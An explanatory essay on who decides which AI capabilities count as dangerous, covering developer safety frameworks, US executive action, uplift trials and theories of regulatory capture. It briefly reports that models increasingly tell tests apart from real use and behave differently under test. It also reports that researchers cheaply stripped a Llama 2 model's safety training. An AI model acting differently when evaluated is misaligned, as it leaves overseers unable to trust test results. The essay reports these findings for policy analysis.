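# Who decides which AI capabilities count as dangerous, and whose interests the decision serves

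## What does it mean to class an AI capability as dangerous?

Since about 2023, the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, several legislatures and a few security agencies have singled out abilities that they think could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. When a system has such an ability, or might have it, its developer may have to run extra tests, hold back the product, report to a government or apply for an export licence. Other harms that people attribute to AI, including discriminatory decisions, mass surveillance and lost jobs, rarely trigger such controls. Researchers, companies and officials disagree about what should trigger them and who gains from the current choices.

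A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that a developer, law or agency has singled out as able to cause severe harm. The definition combines a fact about the system with a decision people make about it, and public debate often fails to separate the two.

### Capability, risk and classification

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, "in specific conditions". Any claim about what a model can do is therefore about that model in a particular set-up. The same model may fail a task in a chat window and complete it once engineers give it a search engine, a way to run code and more computing time.

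The same review defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Risk depends on the model's ability, how many people want to misuse it, what skills and materials they have, and how well defenders have prepared. A model that finds software flaws poses little risk while only the software's maintainers can use it, but much more once criminals can use it too.

Release decisions therefore change the risk but not the capability. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut users off. Users still find *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, but the company can fix the safeguards in response. It loses this control when it releases an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone may download, because nobody can later withdraw access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh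 and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

*Classification* is the formal decision that a capability or a model falls in a controlled category. A person or institution makes that decision at a particular time, and it has consequences even if the facts behind it are wrong. Two people can agree on everything a model can do and still disagree on its classification, because they differ over how likely misuse is or how much risk the model's benefits would justify.

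### Who makes the decision

Most of the early lines came from the developers themselves. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's own document naming the capabilities it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues. At its core is a conditional promise. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs to. X is a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards, review or restrictions begin. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds"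 to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (The wording is from the version of its policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed.)

Once a developer judges that a model has reached a threshold, it may strengthen protections against theft of the weights, filter the model's outputs, limit access to vetted customers or postpone the release. Some frameworks also provide for halting development. The developer describes its tests and the model's risks in a *system card*, a document published with the model. The same company usually writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and interprets the results. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking the company's decision about acceptable risk before release.

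Lawmakers put a definition in a statute and attach duties to it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers to share certain information about risks, and SB 53 also covers incident reporting. A code of practice that accompanies the European act adds guidance on evaluations, information security and serious incidents for the most advanced models. Because ability is hard to measure, legislators often use a *compute threshold* instead, a limit set in training operations or chip performance. A statute binds companies that would not have volunteered, but Toh and Jain criticize statutes as slow and coarse. They also criticize the developers' frameworks for lacking independent verification.

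Security agencies work by designating models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers that join the voluntary scheme give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not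 release it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question.

Trade agencies have a stronger tool, the export licence, which a company needs before it can supply controlled technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary hostile to the decision, argues that officials used export-control law for a purpose it was not designed for and relied on no formal test or agreed threshold. If that is correct, officials can place a model in a controlled category before anyone has measured it against a threshold.

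### How testers measure a capability

For weapons and cyberattacks, testers usually want to measure *uplift*, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of doing harm compared with the tools they already had. The cheapest tests measure this only indirectly. Testers give the model exam questions or a coding problem and infer from the score how useful it would be to someone with bad intentions. "Red teams" act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. An uplift study measures uplift more directly by giving some participants the model and others only the internet, then having everyone attempt the same task.

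Such studies differ a lot in realism. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used only computer tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific or technical training and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. A laboratory trial is closer to the feared event, but participants still work on a harmless substitute for a weapon.

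Test results alone do not determine which capabilities count as dangerous, partly because, as Karnofsky explains, easy tests stop being informative just when models become good enough to worry about. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but one that passes may still be far from able to guide an amateur through building a weapon. He proposes defining the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, then designing tests around them that are easier to run. He concedes that a model that passes a test in a controlled environment might still not raise risk in the world. Low scores can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

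Someone then has to decide how to classify a model when test results are inconclusive. In 2025 several developers chose *precautionary classification*, treating a model as over a threshold because tests could not rule it out. They released the models with additional safeguards. The same data would have supported the opposite policy of treating a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, and no experiment can determine which policy is right.

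The thresholds are also open to interpretation, because it is unclear how much help counts as "significant." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits Anthropic with one fairly precise quantity, for the acceleration of AI research, but objects that the company did not explain how it would measure that acceleration. The other thresholds had no numbers. AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

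### A worked example

Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for making a pathogen, using only web search, and another 100 attempt it using web search and an AI model. Five succeed in the first group and eight in the second.

The model has raised the success rate from 5% to 8%, which is 3 percentage points more. It has also multiplied the rate by 8/5 = 1.6, which is 60 percent more. Both statements are correct and they describe the same eight people and the same five. A writer who wanted to calm readers would pick the 3, and one who wanted to alarm them would pick the 60. Either figure alone hides something, as a comparison with two other imaginary trials makes plain:

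| Succeed with web search | Succeed with the model | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 3 points | 60% |
| 50 of 100 | 53 of 100 | 3 points | 6% |
| 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 30 points | 60% |

Is 5 to 8 too much? The trial cannot answer, because the answer needs numbers from outside it. As a rough formula, the extra harm to expect is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

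where *N* is the number of people who would try, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are their chances of success with and without the model, and *H* is the average harm from one success. With a difference of 0.03, ten attempts a year would yield 0.3 extra successes, and a thousand attempts would yield 30. If a success means a small local poisoning, some people might tolerate the lower figure for the sake of a model that also helps doctors. If it means a pandemic, hardly anyone would. Estimates of *N* and *H* come from intelligence work, history and guesswork, and the amount of harm worth accepting is a value judgement.

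With groups of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.6 runs from roughly 0.5 to 4.7, so the result is compatible with the model halving novices' success rate or more than quadrupling it.

Real data are no easier to interpret. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Together, the tasks model the synthesis of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. Yet the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The researchers later added an analysis pooling all the tasks, which estimated the AI group's success rate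 on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A reader could accurately report this trial as showing no significant uplift, suggesting modest uplift, or failing to rule out a doubling. The primary result deserves the most weight because the team chose that measure in advance, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. The models date from mid-2025, so the trial cannot establish what newer ones would do.

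### Which harms make the lists

Most frameworks cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many add the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of every other capability, and some form of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's command. Several developers have added manipulation, in which AI changes people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness.

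Lists of dangerous AI capabilities usually omit discrimination, surveillance, military use and effects on labour. Bengio and colleagues tabulate the risks that twelve company frameworks covered before this year's revisions. Two listed discrimination, and none listed surveillance, military use or job loss. Their own review includes labour-market effects as a risk but dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on the most advanced systems. Government lists also have gaps. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that Executive Order 14409 creates no broader safeguards for privacy, civil liberties, consumers or people who suffer discrimination. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, in the sense of building human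 values into systems, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

Other authors draw the boundary differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with many Chinese companies and institutes among its contributors, includes employment within its five areas of risk. It acknowledges that military AI is dangerous but excludes it from its scope.

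There is a reasonable case for keeping lists of dangerous capabilities short. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, and for abilities that might arrive soon. Discrimination does not require an advanced model, and many countries already have laws against it. Job losses could well exceed $100 billion, but they would build up from many models and many employers' choices, so there is no obvious place to set a threshold. The case for leaving out surveillance and military use is weaker, because a more capable model clearly lets its owner do more in those areas.

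Whoever classes a capability as dangerous chooses which harms to count, how much uplift is too much and what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Developers, legislators and agencies also stand to gain or lose by those choices. Companies have products to sell, and the order that gives the NSA its threshold is also intended to secure access to covered models for federal agencies. How much have evidence and self-interest each influenced which capabilities are classed as dangerous?

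## Why might interests, and not only evidence, decide the classification?

Test results often don't settle whether a capability counts as dangerous, so the people who decide can follow their own interests, knowingly or not. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem for decades in trucking, oil, radio and drug safety. Their main theories predate modern AI, so applying them here takes some extrapolation.

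### What an industry can get from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments can coerce in ways companies cannot, such as by forbidding a competitor to open for business. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and help with fixing prices. Subsidies tend to attract newcomers who then share them, so established firms generally prefer control over entry. When Stigler wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

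Voters far outnumber any industry, but each loses only a little from a bad rule and would have to spend time finding out about it. The industry gains a lot from the same rule and can offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. Stigler conjectured that a concentrated industry can put more into seeking favorable rules, which would matter in AI, where a few companies build the most advanced models.

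George Stigler's study of truck weight limits is the closest parallel to a capability threshold, because a weight limit is also a technical number with a public justification. By the early 1930s every US state regulated the size and weight of trucks. Heavy trucks damage roads, but the railways also wanted to limit competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 if it served only one. The number of stations a truck serves has no obvious effect on road damage, which suggests that the lower limit was meant to protect the railways.

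Stigler found that states had looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks competed less with railways) and where roads were better. Together, these three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Road quality is a legitimate public reason for a weight limit, so private interest was not the whole explanation even in Stigler's own data. For six-wheel trucks, though, the effect of road quality could be due to chance.

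If AI followed this pattern, established developers would ask for the rules. They would favour licences and tests that newcomers struggle to afford, and would want the list of dangers to include abilities that make rivals' products look unsafe. An open-weight model is a substitute for a paid service, much as margarine is for butter, so companies that sell access would have a reason to emphasise the dangers of free downloads. The list would omit harms if controlling them would burden the established developers' main business without removing a competitor. Job losses are a plausible example, since companies sell many AI products as a way to save labour.

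Stigler did not expect industries to get everything they wanted. Official procedures cause costly delay, and powerful outsiders get a say. Small firms also gain more from politics than they would from a cartel. Under the original US oil import quotas, the smallest refiners were allotted imports equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. AI laws that spare small developers would therefore be consistent with his theory.

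The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. In Stigler's study of when states began to license occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, as he acknowledged. An assessment in ProMarket fifty years later says that he "overclaims". The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that improve health or safety overall may still weaken competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and many smaller US banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010 raised their costs.

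### When a costly rule pays

A rule can cost a company money and still leave it better off. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose that classing a capability as dangerous costs every developer $50 million a year in testing, security and paperwork. A small rival that was earning $40 million a year would now lose $10 million, so it leaves the market. Some of its customers move to the leading company, which earns an extra $20 million a year for each rival that goes. If *n* rivals leave, the leader's annual gain in millions of dollars is

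20*n* − 50

The leader loses $10 million if two rivals leave and gains $10 million if three do. Suppose the classification also delays the leader's own release, at a cost of $30 million a year. If *n* rivals leave, the leader's gain is then 20*n* − 80 million dollars, so it breaks even with four departures and needs a fifth to come out ahead.

| Rivals that leave | Leader's gain, no delay ($ million a year) | Leader's gain, with delay ($ million a year) |
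|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −80 |
| 1 | −30 | −60 |
| 2 | −10 | −40 |
| 3 | +10 | −20 |
| 4 | +30 | 0 |
| 5 | +50 | +20 |

The same company may want a wider or a narrower category depending on these numbers. If only the leader's model reaches the threshold, the leader pays the full $80 million and no rivals leave the market, so it will want the category narrowed until its own model falls outside. If a lower threshold would also cover five small rivals, the leader gains $20 million and might support it. With only three such rivals, it would again oppose the classification. A large competitor slightly behind the leader might prefer a threshold that covers only the leader.

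The result also depends on the cost being the same for every company. If each company's cost were proportional to its revenue, the small rivals might survive and the leader would lose its reason to support the rule. Anyone who suspects a company of wanting a classification for profit therefore needs to know what compliance costs, how many rivals it would drive out and where their customers would go, figures that outsiders rarely have.

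### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few politicians would defend a rule by saying that it enriches the market leader. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by Bruce Yandle, explains how such rules win support anyway. Yandle was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. After joining another federal body in 1976, he had been surprised to find that many regulators already understood economics, and that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them.

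His example is the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them, because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave legislators a reason they could state in public.

In AI, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear an engineered pandemic or a crippling cyberattack. The bootleggers would be the developers that can afford the controls, along with companies that sell testing and security. Both groups would ask for the rule, and the capabilities most likely to be on the list are those where restriction has both a serious moral case and a commercial benefit. A harm with sincere campaigners but no profiting ally would be less likely to be listed, which might help explain why discrimination is absent. But a single AI company can belong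 to both groups, because its staff may sincerely fear the technology it sells.

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a regulatory economist's later review of the theory, finds that the kind of moral, or "Baptist", argument that wins can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. If that holds for AI, companies that want a rule would defend it as a safety measure under one president and as a national security measure under another.

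Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude". Its weakness is that nearly every rule has both a moral defence and somebody who profits, so finding both proves little. Details on which the two groups would disagree are more informative. A Baptist also wants the police to arrest bootleggers. Likewise, someone concerned only about biological weapons should want a rule to cover the powerful models that a company uses internally, and should want outsiders to check the tests. A company that wants only market share would be content with a rule that restricts its rivals' releases.

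### Threats to survival

*Securitisation* is the practice of presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. In his mid-1990s essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treats the word "security" as a speech act, like making a promise or naming a ship. An official who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Wæver warns that people in power can use this move to take control of an issue, and that self-serving use of it is hard to avoid.

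Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they extended it from military affairs to four other sectors (environmental, economic, societal and political). The move can fail because, according to E-International Relations, an academic website, an audience has to accept that the threat is existential before leaders can set aside normal procedures.

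Securitisation could shape the lists of dangerous AI capabilities without anyone making money from it. If it did, the lists would be full of abilities that resemble an enemy attack, such as making pathogens or breaking into power grids, and security officials would be the ones asking for controls. Harms that build up slowly across many workplaces would be left to ordinary politics. The theory also suggests why the lists leave out surveillance and military use, since a government is unlikely to present its own instruments as threats to its survival. This explanation is more specific than Stigler's, and the omission is hard to justify on grounds of severity.

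Executive Order 14409 only partly fits the theory. The secrecy around its threshold and tests is to be expected for a security matter, but a voluntary scheme is a mild response to a threat to national survival.

A threat may still be real when a capability is labelled a security threat. Wæver was interested in the label's effects and doubted that it always helps. Treating environmental damage as a security issue, for example, brings in ideas of attack and defence and gives the state a leading role that may not suit the problem. The same doubt applies to AI systems that find software flaws, since companies and volunteers outside government do much of the repair work.

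### What agencies want

Officials have interests of their own, even when no company is lobbying them. Yandle came to think that regulators minimise their own costs rather than society's. He named the cost of making a mistake, the cost of enforcement and the political cost of annoying legislators. Simple, uniform rules reduce the first two. For example, US regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. An AI regulator with these incentives would favour a threshold it can measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, over a judgement about misuse that might be wrong.

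Agencies also face uneven blame for their mistakes. If an agency clears a model and a criminal then uses it in an attack, the agency can expect an inquiry, but if it holds back a harmless model, the people who would have benefited may never find out what they missed. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to classify capabilities as dangerous as a precaution, at least for spectacular harms. Legislators can press agencies to be more lenient. Yandle cites research finding that the FTC was less likely to act against companies headquartered in the districts of congressmen on its oversight committees.

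Agencies also compete over jurisdiction, and Yandle counted this competition among the influences on how much regulation a government produces. A new category of danger can bring staff, laboratories and money to whichever agency tests for it. A signals-intelligence agency would probably emphasise cyberattacks, while a trade agency would probably emphasise exports. A labour or civil-rights agency might produce quite a different list of dangerous capabilities.

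An agency's goals may conflict. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, is often cited as a regulator controlled by its industry. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe research by Christopher Carrigan which found that much of the pressure in the industry's favour came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. Executive Order 14409 may create a similar conflict, because it is meant both to promote AI innovation and to guard against its dangers. Federal agencies that want to use a capable model also have a reason to seek early access to it, even if they don't want to restrict it.

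### What would show that an industry captured a rule

*Regulatory capture* is regulation that an industry has steered away from the public interest and towards its own. Many people associate the term with Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that his article never used it. Daniel Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. In their view, a full case for it has to do three things:

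1. State what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted with intent to bring about the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is difficult to meet in AI because a claim of capture depends on knowing what policy would have been without the industry's influence, as the legal scholar Engstrom (2013) points out, and people disagree about that. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This works only where legislators have said what they want, so it can't be applied to developers' own frontier safety frameworks, which have no public mandate. A company that words its own threshold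 to protect its sales acts in its own interest, but it has not captured a regulator.

Another possible test, from welfare economics, is whether the expected harm that controls would prevent is greater than their cost. If it is, the capability counts as dangerous. Not everyone would accept this test, and the estimates would be rough, but it is specific enough to debate.

Showing that a company benefits from a classification does not meet the standard. It may have benefited by coincidence, through an official's mistake or as a by-product of a good rule. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss cite US limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi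 inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but laws are also hard to change, and the public may have liked this one.

Neither a motive nor a revealing remark is enough to show that an industry has captured its regulator. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to adopt the railways' view. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it contains only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter. An AI executive's private hope that a rule will hurt competitors would be limited evidence for the same reason.

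It can be a mistake to infer that whoever benefits from a decision influenced it. In 1927, for example, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to enlarge the broadcast band, which kept out competitors to existing stations. Later writers commonly attributed the decision to those stations' quiet influence, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence in the record that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

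Better evidence would include drafts of a rule from before and after a company intervened, records of what the company asked for, and the reasons officials gave for the change. Interviews with people who lobby on AI can supply some of this. Even with such evidence, few cases would meet the definition of capture, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss accept that the definition may miss real cases. They find proof of its third element elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which is probably the closest to a complete example. A failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that companies had no influence.

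Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. For example, controls on a capability might prevent $300 million of expected harm a year and cost society $200 million, for a net benefit of $100 million. If the leading company then persuades officials to extend the controls to its rivals' harmless models, adding $60 million in costs and no safety, the rule still does $40 million of good. Carpenter and Moss call this *weak capture*, and it is a reason to repair the rule. If the extension added $150 million in costs, the public would lose $50 million a year and would be better off with no rule or a new one. They call this *strong capture* and suspect it is rare.

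Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. Moss and Carpenter think this *corrosive capture* is now probably more common than building barriers against newcomers. Companies can easily unite behind lower costs for everyone, whereas a barrier to entry helps some of them and hurts others. Anyone asking which companies gain from listing biological weapons should also ask which gain from leaving a capability off the list, or defining it so narrowly that no current product qualifies.

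Industry influence need not involve bad faith. Regulators may come to share an industry's way of seeing a problem, which James Kwak calls *cultural capture*. They may also depend on companies for technical information, and AI is a clear case because developers know their models best. Nolan McCarty's work, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that decisions in complex fields can appear to favour industry even when officials pursue the public interest, and that the results may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

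For the same reason, it would be a mistake to dismiss a warning because the company giving it stands to gain. Heavy trucks did damage the roads, even though the railways profited from limits on them. In the invented example, the leader gains $10 million a year when three rivals leave and its own release is not delayed. It gains the same amount whether the capability could help someone cause a pandemic or the tests were wrong and the capability is harmless. The profit is a good reason to check the company's evidence, especially if the company chose which results to publish, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the capability is.

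## How do AI developers choose their own danger categories?

An AI developer can rewrite its frontier safety framework without asking anyone outside the company. It can follow its own interests when it picks the capabilities to track, sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached one, or decides what happens next.

The table compares four frameworks: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025), and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025). Where a company has several top thresholds, the table lists only one.

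| Developer | Tracked categories | A top threshold | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "Critical" in cyber: the model builds working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | Halt development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
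| Anthropic (July 2026) | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Novel weapons: the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Apply at least the existing weapons safeguards to more uses; stricter measures are only a recommendation to the industry |
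| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Manipulation: the model can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | Internal governance bodies | Make a case that the safeguards are adequate before release |
| Meta (February 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | "Critical": the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Senior managers | Stop development and restrict access |

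Insiders make the final decision at all four companies. Their lists are similar, with some important differences. Anthropic tests cyber skills and blocks some cyber requests, but it has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. A model's cyber skills could therefore reach OpenAI's highest cyber level without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given nuclear weapons a lower priority. Anthropic's thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a second tier that it studies but does not formally track. OpenAI's reason was that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company cannot fully study the risk. A company can therefore take a capability off its main list because it can't test for it, however severe the harm would be.

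### What gets onto the list

OpenAI gives an unusually explicit account of how it chooses. Since April 2025 it has tracked a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable causal path from the AI system to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm would be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
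4. *Net new*: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

The last two criteria help to keep out job losses, which would probably arrive gradually, and algorithmic discrimination, which was already common in 2021.

Persuasion had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, but the company removed it in the revision that introduced the criteria. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through rules on how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI justifies the removal on the grounds that persuasion does not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need solutions from society as a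 whole.

Removing persuasion from the list had commercial value, since people like talking to persuasive chatbots. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, so OpenAI could not have sold a chatbot that scored "high" for persuasion until it lowered the score. After the removal, a persuasion score could no longer block a launch.

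There is also a decent technical case for dropping persuasion. Persuasion acts through many small effects on many people, and it would be hard to trace thousands of deaths to one model's persuasiveness. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and applied them to persuasion in the same document, so persuasion's failure to meet them is not independent evidence that it didn't belong. The commercial explanation would be much more plausible if test scores from early 2025 showed that OpenAI's models were approaching "high" for persuasion when the company dropped the category.

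Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a model to change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings. Google cited its own research into how AI systems manipulate people. Its threshold requires severe harm, so a company can evidently write a persuasion threshold for catastrophic harm. Google also sells a chatbot, so if commercial interest alone explained these choices, we would expect it to have left manipulation out. But the addition placed little burden on Google as long as no model came near the threshold. I think the episode is evidence against OpenAI's claim that persuasion does not fit, but only weak evidence about either company's motives.

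Even with manipulation included, the lists are narrow. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a UC Berkeley paper, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published by the end of 2024. They found "relative consensus" on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. Some frameworks also included persuasion and, to some extent, deception. The frameworks left out slower damage to society, such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. Raman and colleagues object that this sidelines the industry's accountability for such outcomes. Their own eight categories include discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption.

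The four companies' lists may be similar because the companies have all followed the same evidence, but they have also borrowed from each other, so the lists are not independent judgements. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria and that its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

The Berkeley team's first draft, in November 2024, set thresholds only for malicious uses of advanced capabilities. The team added the social harms after a workshop, written comments and new policy proposals changed their minds. These researchers had no model to sell, yet they began with roughly the same list as the companies. This suggests that the narrowness comes partly from how the field thinks about risk, so a short list doesn't prove that somebody was protecting a product.

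### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's 2025 revision also lets the company relax its safeguards for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

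The justification follows from the definition of uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices succeed at some dangerous task using web search and 20% succeed using OpenAI's model without safeguards. The model adds 15 percentage points. If a rival's unprotected model already gets novices to 18%, OpenAI's adds only 2 points, and strict safeguards would greatly inconvenience legitimate users while providing little protection.

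This reasoning works for a single company, but it gets worse as more companies rely on it. A third developer can point to the first two and claim that its own model adds almost nothing. Each claim may be correct while the success rate stays at 18% or more, because no developer has a reason to be the first to lower it. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the careless rival sets a minimum only relative to that rival, so the minimum can keep falling if the rival becomes more careless.

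OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Under another part of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and no such conditions apply. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause on rivals in either of its August 2026 posts about Astra, the model discussed below. Having the option to use the clause has clear commercial value, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI has used it to win sales.

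Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company would do itself from what it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

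Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will hold its own back until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help make novel biological weapons but had not reached that threshold would not trigger either promise. The company writes that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

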